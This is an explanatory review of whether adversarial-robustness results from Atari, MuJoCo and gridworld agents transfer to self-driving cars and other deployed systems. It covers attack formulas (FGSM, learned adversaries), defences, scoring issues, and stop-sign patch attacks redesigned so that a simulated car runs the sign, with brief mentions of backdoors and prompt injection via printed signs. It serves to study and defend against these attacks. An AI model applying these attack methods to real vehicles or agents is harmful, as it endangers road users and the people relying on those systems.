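# Do robustness findings from video game agents transfer to deployed autonomous systems?

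## What does it mean for a robustness finding to transfer?

Robustness is the degree to which a system keeps working when someone attacks it or when the world differs from what its designers expected. Much of the research on the robustness of artificial agents, programs that take in observations and choose actions, comes from video games, physics simulations and board games. Such agents now also drive cars, fly drones and move robot arms, and some are language models that browse the web or run commands on a computer. Whether the results from games hold for these systems is an open question, and it matters to anyone who has to decide how far to trust them.

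The question arises because experiments are easier to run in simulation than on physical machines. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) point out in *Sim2Real Predictivity* that simulators can run orders of magnitude faster than real time and in many copies at once, so an agent can gather decades of experience in days. Collisions in simulation also do no damage, whereas in their tests on a physical robot they capped each run at 40 collisions to protect the machine. Simulation let Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) test 192 configurations of attack and defence in *RoAd-RL*, a software library for attacking simulated agents. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), which compares robot policies in simulation and on real hardware, draws on 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones.

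The number of trials matters because serious failures can be rare. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of producing at least one failure. A deliberate search may find one far sooner, which is why researchers simulate attacks even when they don't expect a real attacker.

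### The agents and their environments

Most game agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action; the environment then changes and returns a reward. The *policy* is the learned rule that turns observations into actions, and an *episode* is one run from start to finish. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of the return

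$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the general version that Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out, the agent never sees the true state of the environment, only an observation of it. An attacker can work in that gap, misleading the agent while the world stays as it was.

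Four kinds of environment supply most of the findings.

The Arcade Learning Environment, described in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017), offers dozens of Atari 2600 games. The agent usually sees the screen and responds with a joystick action. In the Farama Foundation's version of *Pong*, it sees a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels and chooses from 18 actions to move a paddle and keep a ball out of its goal. The original games contain no randomness, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of moves. Machado and colleagues therefore added "sticky actions", which make the console sometimes repeat the previous action instead of the new one.

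MuJoCo is a physics simulator for jointed bodies. Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* uses it to simulate a flat two-legged figure. The agent observes 17 positions and velocities and sets the torque on six joints. It earns reward for forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, or 50 simulated seconds.

A gridworld is a board of squares. The agent observes the whole board or the squares near it, moves one square at a time, and may have to fetch a key or open a door before it reaches a goal. Agents take so little compute to train that a researcher can produce hundreds of them.

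Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. An agent observes the position, then places a stone or passes, and it receives a reward only at the end of the game, for winning. Strong programs such as AlphaZero learned by playing against themselves.

*Game and simulator agents* are agents that operate in closed environments like these. A *deployed system* is a complete product or physical machine in use, or a language-model agent with real tools. It has more parts than a game or simulator agent. In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri divide the software of an autonomous machine into perception, which works out what is there; planning, which decides where to go; and control, which turns the plan into steering or motor commands. An Atari agent often does all three in a single network.

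Video game agents and deployed autonomous systems can both be tested in a *closed loop*, where their actions change what they observe next. A mistake may then grow, as when a car drifts and sees increasingly unfamiliar views of the road, or the agent may soon recover. Testing a sign detector on stored photographs is not closed-loop, because its output doesn't affect what it sees next.

### Attackers and what they can do

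A claim about robustness means little without a *threat model*, a description of what the attacker wants, what they can see and change, and what resources they have. Carlini and colleagues group these assumptions into goals, knowledge and capabilities. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that predict the consequences of their own actions, uses finer categories, which also cover when the attack happens (for example, during training or once the model is in use) and whether its effect persists after an update.

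An attacker with *white-box* access knows everything about the model, including its internal weights. An attacker with *black-box* access can at most send inputs and observe the outputs. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, calls anything in between gray-box. When a defence is tested, it also matters whether the attacker is *adaptive*, meaning that they know the defence and design the attack around it. Carlini and colleagues regard tests without an adaptive attacker as being "of very limited utility" because, as cryptographers have long assumed, the workings of a defence will not stay secret.

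Black-box attackers often rely on *attack transferability*, which means that an attack built against one model also works on another. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, consider an attacker who knows the target's learning algorithm but not its random starting weights, and one who does not even know the algorithm. Either can train a substitute model, build an attack against it, and use that attack on the target. A *finding* transfers when a result from one setting correctly predicts the result in another. This can happen even when a particular attack does not transfer. For example, an attack built in a simulator may have no effect on a real robot, while a new attack built for the robot exposes the same weakness.

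Several kinds of attack will recur. An *observation perturbation* is a small deliberate change to what the agent senses. The ball in Pong stays where it is and only the picture of it changes, often under a rule that no pixel may move by more than some amount $\epsilon$. Carlini and colleagues write one common measure of robustness to such changes as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' :\, D(x,x') < \epsilon} L\big(f(x'), y\big)\right].$$

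One way to measure the robustness of a model $f$ is to find, for each input $x$ with correct answer $y$, the altered input $x'$ within distance $\epsilon$ that produces the largest error $L$, then average these errors over inputs. Finding the exact worst case is usually infeasible, so researchers approximate it by running attacks. A weak attack therefore makes a model look more robust than it is.

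An *adversarial policy* is an opponent trained to make a particular agent fail, using only ordinary moves in the shared environment. A *backdoor*, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when a trigger is present. *Prompt injection* hides instructions in material that a language-model agent reads, such as a web page, to redirect the agent. The most common defence, *adversarial training*, trains a model on attacks so that it resists them. Agents also fail without an attacker because of *distribution shift*, a difference between training conditions and conditions of use.

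### How researchers keep score

The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which an attack reaches its stated goal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat it as an estimate of a probability that depends on the system under attack and also on what counts as success, which goals the attacker pursues and under what conditions. Allowing more tries is enough to change the rate. If each try works one time in five, independently of the others, an attacker with ten tries succeeds at least once 89% of the time, so the same system could have a success rate of 20% in one paper and 89% in another. Chouldechova and colleagues consider a comparison of two rates sound when the rates estimate comparable quantities and each measures its own quantity validly. They give a parallel from medicine, where nobody would rank two treatments by comparing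 two-year survival under one with three-year survival under the other.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of systems that act in the physical world, distinguishes how often a backdoor triggers the attacker's chosen behaviour from how much a visible patch degrades a robot's work. These are different risks, so readers learn nothing from a table that ranks one above the other.

Attacks can also succeed at different levels. An attack has *component-level* success when it fools one part, such as a sign detector, and *system-level* success when it makes the whole system misbehave. The first doesn't guarantee the second, since a car whose detector briefly misses a sign may still stop. *Towards Safe World Models* asks researchers to report the furthest effect they have demonstrated in the chain from a change inside the model to a changed plan, a changed action, and actual harm.

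Detectors need another measure, *ROC-AUC*. A detector gives each case a suspicion score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold set by its user. Lowering the threshold catches more bad cases but causes more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the share of bad cases caught against the share of good cases wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. ROC-AUC is the area under this curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The measure does not reflect how rare bad cases are. If one input in a thousand is manipulated, a detector that catches 95% of manipulated inputs and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones will raise more than fifty false alarms for every real catch.

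### Six claims that can come apart

A study of a game agent may support several claims at once, and some may hold in a new setting while others fail:

1. A weakness exists: some attack within the threat model makes the agent fail.
2. The weakness has a certain size, such as a halved score or success in 80% of attempts.
3. It works in a certain way. Perhaps the policy leans on a handful of pixels, or has never met an opponent who plays badly on purpose.
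4. One agent is more robust than another.
5. A defence helps, meaning that the agent does better under attack with it than without it.
6. A detector works: it ranks manipulated inputs or backdoored models above clean ones.

The existence of a weakness can transfer even when the ranking of agents by robustness does not. In an invented example, a team trains two driving agents, A and B, in a simulator and lets an attacker slightly alter the camera image. Each agent finishes 95 of 100 laps without the attack, but under attack A finishes 40 and B finishes 75, because B spends a tenth of a second cleaning up each image before it acts. The team then puts both agents in a small real car. Each finishes 18 of 20 laps without the attack, but under attack A finishes 12 and B finishes 7. The simulator paused while B cleaned its images, whereas the real car keeps moving, so B steers late and what remains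 of the attack is then enough to push it off the track. The attack harms both agents in the car, as it did in the simulator, but a team that chose B for its robustness would have chosen the less robust agent for the car.

The sizes did not match in this case either, and size and ranking need separate measures, as *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) explains. Pearson correlation measures how close the scores in the two settings lie to a straight line, but a simulator can rank agents correctly even when the scores are far from one. Spearman correlation uses only the order, so it treats a swap between two nearly equal agents like a swap between a good one and a bad one. The paper proposes the *mean maximum rank violation*, which weights each wrongly ordered pair by the real-world gap between the two agents, takes the largest error for each agent and averages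 them. A and B finished 60% and 35% of their laps on the track, and the simulator ranked them in the wrong order, so it scores 0.25, where 0 would be perfect.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* also compares failure patterns, checking whether the same disturbances, such as new lighting or an unfamiliar object, hurt the agents most in both settings. A match makes it more plausible that the weakness works in the same way, though the same disturbance can hurt two agents for different reasons.

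Findings of weakness arguably transfer better than findings of robustness. Carlini and colleagues hold that a model which fails under tiny bounded changes will "almost certainly" fail under more realistic attacks, whereas resisting tiny changes guarantees nothing about realistic ones. This reasoning is strongest when the realistic attacker can do everything the laboratory attacker can and more, but many real attackers lack some of the laboratory attacker's abilities. Someone who puts a poster beside a road can change part of the scene a great deal but cannot control the individual pixels that reach the car's software. When each attacker can do things the other cannot, experiments are needed to determine whether a system vulnerable to one is also vulnerable to the other.

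### What would count as evidence

The strongest evidence comes from running the same attack, defence or detector in both settings. Kadian and colleagues provide a model for such a test, although they studied ordinary navigation rather than attacks. They laid out obstacles in a real laboratory, made a simulated copy from a 3D scan, and ran nine navigation models in both, using the same code for the simulated agent and the robot. They wanted to measure *predictivity*, the likelihood that a method that beats another in the simulator will also beat it on the robot. They considered this more important in judging a simulator than how realistic it looks. The same design would also work for agents under attack, provided that the threat model and the definition of success are the same in simulation and on the robot.

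Even a paired test can mislead when it includes few real-world trials. If an attack fails in all of 20 real attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The attack may also have failed because of a flaw in its design, such as a pattern that the camera blurred but that would have worked if the attacker had allowed for blur. A single success on a real machine shows that a weakness exists there, but it takes many failures by attackers who adapted to the machine to show that it doesn't.

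Similar patterns in separate studies are weaker evidence. If one group breaks Atari agents with small image changes and another breaks a car's camera system, the two results could have a common cause, unrelated causes, or reflect a habit of publishing only the attacks that worked. Agreement across many agents and teams makes coincidence less likely and can support a fair case that a weakness is general. It is much weaker support for claims about size or ranking, because the studies measured their results differently. Mohan and colleagues complain that most teams in this field write their own test software and choose their own measures and limits on the attacker, which makes results hard to compare even among simulated agents.

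For some pairs of settings, a direct test of transfer is impossible. An Atari agent cannot drive a car, and a limit on pixel changes has no equivalent for an email that a language model reads. Researchers can instead take a method, such as a procedure for finding backdoors or training an opponent, rebuild it for the new setting, and test whether it works there. If it does, that is evidence that the method transfers, but researchers still have to measure its success rates again in the new setting.

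## How do small changes to observations affect Atari and MuJoCo agents?

Observation perturbations are among the oldest and most studied attacks on game and simulator agents. Researchers borrowed them from work on image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to see can make a network give the wrong label. Because an agent's actions affect its later observations, the damage can also build up from one step to the next.

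### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest of these attacks, and still a standard one, is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker needs a number $J$ that measures the network's error on an input $x$. For a classifier, that is the error relative to the correct label $y$. Games don't come with correct labels, so Huang and colleagues treated the agent's own preferred action as the correct one. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker raises the error, and by how much. FGSM ignores the amount and moves every pixel by the same step $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

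$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. If the network were linear, no other change within the limit of $\epsilon$ per pixel would do more harm. Real networks are only roughly linear over small distances, but that is often enough.

Suppose that an agent playing *Pong* values "up" at 0.3 more than "down". Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the gradient of the difference in value has an L1 norm of 40, meaning that its entries add up to 40 when their signs are ignored. Moving every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction then lowers the difference by about $40\epsilon$. The two actions tie when

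$$0.3 - 40\epsilon = 0, \qquad \epsilon = 0.0075,$$

and any larger step makes the agent choose "down". On the usual scale of 255 grey levels, 0.0075 is about two levels.

Random noise of the same size would do almost nothing. Atari agents often see the last four frames at 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. If the gradient is spread evenly over them, random changes of 0.0075 mostly cancel out and typically shift the difference by 0.0018, which is 168 times less than the attack does. This factor is the square root of the number of inputs, so it is much smaller for MuJoCo agents. For Half Cheetah, which has 17 measurements, an attack is at most about four times as effective as random noise. This may partly explain why MuJoCo researchers allow larger changes, typically 0.05 to 0.15 on normalised measurements, compared with 1/255 or 3/255 per pixel in Atari.

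### Attacks on Atari agents

Huang and colleagues ran the first systematic test in 2017, on *Chopper Command*, *Pong*, *Seaquest* and *Space Invaders*. They trained agents with DQN, which estimates the value of each action and picks the action with the highest value, and with TRPO and A3C, which learn the probabilities of actions directly. An attacker with full access to the network, using the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) with $\epsilon = 0.001$, cut the score by half or more in many cases. DQN agents were generally the most vulnerable.

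A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level, so it disappears when the image is stored in 8-bit format. An attacker would have to alter the numbers inside the agent's software after it has converted the image, which someone who can only change the scene in front of a camera cannot do.

Huang and colleagues also tried concentrating the same total change in a few pixels. At $\epsilon = 0.001$, that total is enough to turn about 28 of the 28,224 values from black to white. These concentrated attacks did the most damage, and they transferred well to agents the attacker had never seen. In Pong, the most effective one drew a fake ball below the real one. Attacks were generally weaker when the attacker had to build them on a substitute agent, and weaker still when the substitute was trained with a different algorithm. They still lowered scores substantially in most games.

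Some perturbations also work across games. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, computed a perturbation from a single frame of one Atari game and added it to every frame of another. She measured the damage as a share of the gap between the agent's normal score and the score it gets by always taking the worst action. The damage was 99% in CrazyClimber, 95% in Pong and 31% in TimePilot, while random noise of the same overall size caused 3% to 8%. The result depends heavily on how the attacker computes the perturbation. With a second standard method, the damage was only 4% in CrazyClimber but 97% in Pong.

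The perturbations often worked by pushing the agent towards one action regardless of the situation. In CrazyClimber, the agent got stuck where almost any other action would have freed it. Korkmaz concludes that agents trained on different games learn some of the same fragile features. The games also share a console, a screen format and a method of image preparation, so her result is weak evidence that anything similar would happen with a camera on a street.

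### When the agent sees one state and the world is in another

Adversarial training, the obvious defence, had worked for image classifiers, but early attempts on agents mostly failed. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, trained a Pong agent with attacks on half its frames. It scored 10 out of a possible 21 without an attack and −21, the lowest possible score, with one. In *Hopper*, a MuJoCo task with a one-legged figure, training with attacks on half the steps reduced the agent's score without an attack from 3,168 to 174. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a general explanation: errors build up over an episode, so strong attacks during training leave the agent with too little reward to learn from, while weak ones teach it little.

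Zhang and colleagues proposed a formal model of the problem, the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state $s$ and the action $a$. The new model adds an adversary $\nu$, who replaces the state that the agent sees with another from an allowed set $B(s)$, usually everything within $\epsilon$ of the truth. The agent acts on the false state, and the world moves on from the true one:

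$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s_t)), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The model leaves out adversarial policies, because their moves change the true state.

For a fixed policy, the value of a state under the worst possible adversary satisfies

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big].$$

The adversary picks the false state $\hat s$ that leads to the lowest total reward over the rest of the episode. This state may not cause the worst immediate action, so FGSM, which computes each frame's perturbation separately, can miss it.

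Zhang and colleagues illustrate the consequences with an environment of three states and two actions. The right action depends on the state and earns 1 point per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best policy without an adversary has a value of 100. An adversary that can replace the observed state with any of the three can make this policy choose the wrong action at every step, which reduces its value to 0. A policy that ignores the state and chooses each action with equal probability has a value of 50 with or without the adversary. The best policy in an ordinary environment can therefore be the worst under attack, and the best policy under attack may have to be random. Sometimes no single policy is best under attack from every starting state.

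*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) still uses this model. The agent acts on perturbed observations during training, but the learning update uses the true states. A simulator can always provide these, whereas a physical robot that learns while deployed has only its sensor readings.

### Three ways to train a more robust agent

The first defence that Zhang and colleagues derived from the model is a *smoothness penalty*, which discourages the policy from reacting strongly to small changes. They proved that the most an adversary can take away is limited by how much it can change the agent's choice of action:

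$$\max_s \big[V(s) - \tilde V(s)\big] \le \alpha \, \max_{s}\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big).$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the action probabilities are the same for both observations and 1 when they don't overlap. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the constant $\alpha$ is about 19,800, while the total discounted reward can't exceed 100. The inequality therefore gives no useful bound unless $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is below about 0.005, and it is more useful as a reason for the penalty than as a guarantee.

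To compute the penalty during training, the algorithm takes each state the agent visits and searches the allowed observations for the one that would change the agent's action the most. It multiplies the size of that change by a chosen weight and adds the result to the ordinary training loss. For a DQN agent, the penalty applies when some allowed observation would give another action a higher value than the preferred one.

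In Atari, an attack that changed each pixel by up to 1/255 cut an ordinary *Pong* agent's score from 21 to −21, while the agent trained with the penalty still scored 21. In *BankHeist*, the ordinary agent's score fell from 1,308 to 56, and the penalty-trained agent's fell only from 1,235 to 1,232. For *Pong*, Zhang and colleagues could also prove that no change within the limit would alter any action during the test games, but in *RoadRunner* they could prove this for fewer than half of the actions.

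MuJoCo agents proved harder to protect. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives a gridworld example in which the policy is a table, not a neural network, yet an adversary who shifts the agent's apparent position by one square can repeatedly steer it into traps. Smoothing a network can't fix this kind of weakness, because the policy itself works badly when the agent's position is uncertain.

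Attacking a fixed policy can be treated as a reinforcement learning problem. The attacker's action is the false observation, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. An attacker trained this way is much stronger than earlier ones. On *Ant*, a four-legged MuJoCo figure, the strongest earlier attack cut an ordinary agent's score from 5,687 to 268, while the learned attacker cut it to −872 by making the figure walk backwards. The defence trains the agent and the attacker in turn, keeping one fixed while the other improves. The agent also gets a memory of past observations, which helps it work out its true state from a series of false ones.

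The table gives average scores from this study. "Under attack" means the agent's lowest score across six types of attack. Each agent faced hundreds of separate attackers.

| Task | Ordinary agent, no attack | Ordinary agent, under attack | Smoothness penalty, under attack | Learned adversary and memory, under attack | All combined, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 636 | 1,076 | 1,224 | 1,772 |
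| Walker2d | 4,472 | 1,086 | 2,908 | 3,219 | 3,239 |
| Ant | 5,687 | −872 | 2,511 | 716 | 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | −660 | 3,028 | 2,485 | 4,806 |

Training against a learned adversary works better than the smoothness penalty on two tasks and worse on the other two, even though all four run on the same physics simulator. Its advantages on Hopper and Walker2d are small compared with the variation between episodes, but it does much worse on Ant. Protection can also lower an agent's score when there is no attack. On HalfCheetah, the unattacked agent with the smoothness penalty scored 3,632, about half as much as the ordinary agent.

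The third approach estimates the worst case without training an attacker. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, first calculate bounds on the network's output to find every action that an attacker could induce in a given state. They then train a second value estimate, which assumes that the attacker will always induce the worst of these actions from the next step onwards:

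$$y_t = r_t + \gamma \min_{a \in A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s_{t+1})} \underline{Q}(s_{t+1}, a).$$

The agent learns to choose actions that score well on both the ordinary and the pessimistic estimate. If two routes lead home and one passes close to a bomb, it learns to take the other, because a small push would do less harm on that route. Training also applies a smoothness penalty, which has more weight in states where a wrong action would do more harm, such as when the ball in Pong is about to reach the paddle.

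In BankHeist, with changes of up to 3/255, the ordinary agent scored 102 points under the strongest attack, one with a smoothness penalty scored 489, and Liang and colleagues' agent scored 754. Under projected gradient descent (PGD), a more common attack that repeats small FGSM steps within the same limit, the agent with the smoothness penalty scored 1,176 and Liang and colleagues' agent scored 1,214, so the two looked almost equally robust.

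Stronger attacks may still lower some of these scores. In its MuJoCo experiments, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a new set of attackers against each agent. It notes that earlier evaluations used far fewer attackers, in some cases 30 or 50.

### Changes outside the limit

All three defences prepare an agent for changes within a set limit. Korkmaz tested agents trained with a smoothness penalty against a perturbation computed from an ordinary CrazyClimber agent. The perturbation did 54.6% of the maximum damage in RoadRunner and 65.9% in Pong, compared with about 2% for random noise. The Pong result is consistent with the proof for that game, which covers only changes of up to 1/255 in each pixel. Korkmaz limited the perturbation's overall size instead, so individual pixels could change by more.

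Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that limiting attacks to small pixel changes has made defences look better than they are, because such changes rarely alter what a picture shows. In a driving simulator, pedestrians were still visible even after changes of 15/255. Their attack uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce a realistic frame that fits the preceding ones but shows something false, such as a crosswalk with nobody on it. It lowered rewards by more than 50% in various environments and broke every defence they tested, including some that use diffusion models to clean up the image.

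However, this attacker sees the true state in real time, knows the policy and its defences, and can replace the whole image. No policy that relies on a single camera can brake for a pedestrian whom the attacker has convincingly erased from every frame. The result is best read as a warning about attackers who control the video feed, and a second sensor may protect against them better than more training would.

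### Do rankings of defences hold between simulators?

If the best defence in one simulator were usually the best in another, there would be some reason to expect it to work on a real machine too. Mohan and colleagues make this comparison directly in RoAd-RL, using 192 configurations that combine six agents, four attack conditions (including no attack) and eight defence settings. Three agents land a spacecraft in *LunarLander*, where each observation contains eight numbers. The other three drive in *Highway-v0*, a simple traffic simulator where each observation contains 25. The defences only process each observation before the agent sees it, so they need no retraining.

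The table shows scores under PGD for DQN and for SAC, an algorithm for continuous actions such as steering. Each score is an average over several attack strengths, divided by the same agent's score without attack or defence, so 1 means no loss.

| Agent | No defence | Moving average | Moving median | Added noise | Coarser values | Outlier clipping | Attack detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
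| LunarLander, DQN | 0.848 | 0.871 | 0.847 | 0.804 | 0.429 | −0.467 | −2.019 |
| LunarLander, SAC | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.656 | 0.556 | 0.346 | −0.846 | −0.634 |
| Highway-v0, DQN | 0.989 | 0.993 | 0.979 | 0.987 | 0.911 | 0.988 | 0.979 |
| Highway-v0, SAC | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.546 | 1.003 | 0.979 | 0.302 | 0.170 |

Mohan and colleagues write that temporal smoothing, the moving average in the table, "consistently achieves strong performance". It is the best defence for SAC in LunarLander, but in Highway-v0 it nearly halves the score of an SAC agent that the attack hadn't harmed. Smoothing averages the last three observations, so the agent acts on information that is typically one step old, and this delay may matter more in traffic. For both algorithms, the Spearman correlation between the two environments' rankings of the six defences is about 0.4, and two random orderings of six items often correlate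 that strongly.

Even this comparison probably makes the defences look better than they are, because the attackers in RoAd-RL are not adaptive and target only the policy. Some high scores also have little to do with robustness. A third algorithm, PPO, scored exactly 1.000 in Highway-v0 under every attack and with every defence, including those that ruined SAC's performance. Most likely, the PPO agent does much the same thing whatever it observes.

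Rankings of agents were more consistent in *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which tested four agents that use world models. These agents turn camera images into a running internal estimate of the situation and learn partly from simulated futures. The tests used ten robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark and ten MuJoCo-based tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. One agent, R2-Dreamer, had the highest average robustness on both benchmarks, and another, Dreamer-Pro, had the lowest. On a scale where 1 is full performance, R2-Dreamer averaged 0.56 in MetaWorld and 0.38 in the Control Suite under the five designed attacks, compared with 0.87 and 0.82 under random noise.

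This ranking is uncertain for two reasons. All four agents used R2-Dreamer's training settings, which may have favoured R2-Dreamer. The robustness score also divides by a fixed maximum rather than by each agent's own performance without attacks. Dreamer-Pro performed worst without attacks, so it would have scored lower than the others even if every agent had lost the same proportion of its performance.

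The type of attack also mattered. Attacks that lowered the agent's estimate of its prospects were the most damaging in 32 of 80 combinations of agent and task, and attacks that made its choice of action more random were the most damaging in 28. Attacks that pushed the action away from the normal one, which are closest to what Huang and colleagues used, were the most damaging in only 12. Timing mattered too, because a false image can linger in the agent's internal estimate. On four Control Suite tasks, attacking only the first half of an episode hurt R2-Dreamer more than attacking only the second half. Attacking every fourth frame did little, apparently because the clean frames corrected the estimate.

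Compressing or filtering the images recovered part of the lost performance, but less when the attacker took the defence into account. Of eight tasks, the benefit was greatest for sliding a plate, where the objects stay recognisable in a blurred image, and smallest for balancing a pole on a cart. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the filters also blur the thin pole, whose exact angle the agent must know to keep it upright.

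## Do attacks on perception make self-driving cars fail?

An Atari agent is often a single network, so an attacker who changes the network's output changes the agent's action. Most cars with self-driving or driver-assistance features have several programs between the camera and the brakes, and any of them may compensate for an earlier mistake. The game results therefore give good reason to expect that an attacker can fool a car's sign detector, but much less reason to expect that the car will then run a stop sign.

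### From the camera to the brakes

In a common design, a *detector* draws a box around each sign, vehicle and pedestrian in the camera image. A *tracker* links the boxes from one image to the next, so a sign that appears in fifty images in a row counts as one object. A planner and a controller then use the tracked objects to drive the car.

An attack can fail at any of these stages. Blur, glare or an awkward angle may spoil a printed pattern before it reaches the detector, and the tracker keeps an object through short gaps in detection. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) uses one set of tracker settings from Apollo, Baidu's driving software, under which the tracker adds an object after four detections in a row and drops it after six misses in a row. If an attack makes the detector miss a sign in 60% of images, independently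 each time, the chance that it misses the sign in any given six images in a row is only 5%. At a miss rate of 90%, the chance is 53%, so a somewhat stronger attack can have a far greater effect.

Even when an attack misleads the driving system, emergency braking or the driver may still prevent an accident. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) notes that earlier work largely ignored both, and includes them in its tests of OpenPilot, a widely used driver-assistance system. OpenPilot was highly vulnerable to printed patches and often failed to detect the vehicle in front at close range. Even without an attack, it sometimes didn't brake hard until it was very close to that vehicle, which leaves the driver little time to intervene.

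Researchers keep finding new weaknesses in individual components. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that black-and-white stripes can distort a system's estimate of how far away an obstacle is. The distorted estimate leads to a collision only if the planner relies on it and no other sensor or safeguard corrects it. If a language model helps drive the car, misleading text on a sign may directly influence the model's decisions, as in the tests described in The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*.

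### Stop signs that fool the detector but not the car

Wang and colleagues tested three published attacks that alter the surface of a stop sign so that a detector misses it. They tried five pairings of these attacks with four detectors. Three of the detectors were versions of YOLO, a popular family of fast detectors, and the fourth was the slower Faster R-CNN.

The tests combined real images with a simulated car. The team put full-size printed signs beside a real road, filmed them from 45 metres away down to 4 metres, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. In a driving simulator, they then deleted detections at random to match the measured rates. The simulated car used a standard tracker, Apollo's planner and OpenPilot's speed controller. It approached the sign ten times at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, the usual speeds on American roads with stop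 signs.

The most effective attack succeeded 71.2% of the time at the component level, and the average over all five pairings was about 45%. None of the attacks worked at the system level, since the car never crossed the stop line.

The braking distance explains most of this. A car that travels at speed $v$ and brakes at a constant rate $a$ needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, and with hard braking of 6 m/s², that is about 15 metres. An attacker therefore has to make the tracker lose the sign, or never find it, before the car is 15 metres away. In one pairing, YOLO v3 still found the altered sign in 90.4% of images taken from 15 to 20 metres away. If misses are independent, the chance of six in a row at that rate is less than one in a million. The attack worked better at greater distances, where the sign is small in the image, but a car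 that misses a sign there still has time to find it.

The 71.2% is also less impressive than it sounds. It comes from YOLO v2, which can't find even an ordinary stop sign at long range:

| Distance | Ordinary sign detected | Altered sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

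The success rate is the detector's miss rate averaged over nine distance ranges, five of which are beyond 20 metres. Averaged the same way, the miss rate for an ordinary stop sign is 66.4%. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

Whether an attack causes a violation also depends on the car. For YOLO v5 at 35 mph, Wang and colleagues tried gentler braking of 3.4 m/s², which lengthens the braking distance from about 20 metres to 36. The same attack now made the car run the stop sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings, and in 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. The simulation may also have been easier for the tracker than a real road, because it deleted detections independently of one another. Real glare or a bad angle can last for many images, and a long run of misses makes a tracker drop a sign.

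### Attacks designed for the whole car

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks with the whole system in mind. They focused on the distances between where the detector can first find an ordinary sign and where the car must brake, and gave more weight to the apparent sizes at which the camera sees the sign for longest. Violations rose from zero to around 70% on average, counting only cases in which the car always stopped for an ordinary sign. Either change alone raised them to between 20% and 30%.

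The attacks succeeded more often at higher speeds. With YOLO v5, the car ran the stop sign in 10% of runs at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph, and the attack had to be adjusted further to reach 10% at 25 mph. A faster car must detect the sign from farther away to stop in time, and these attacks are strongest at longer distances.

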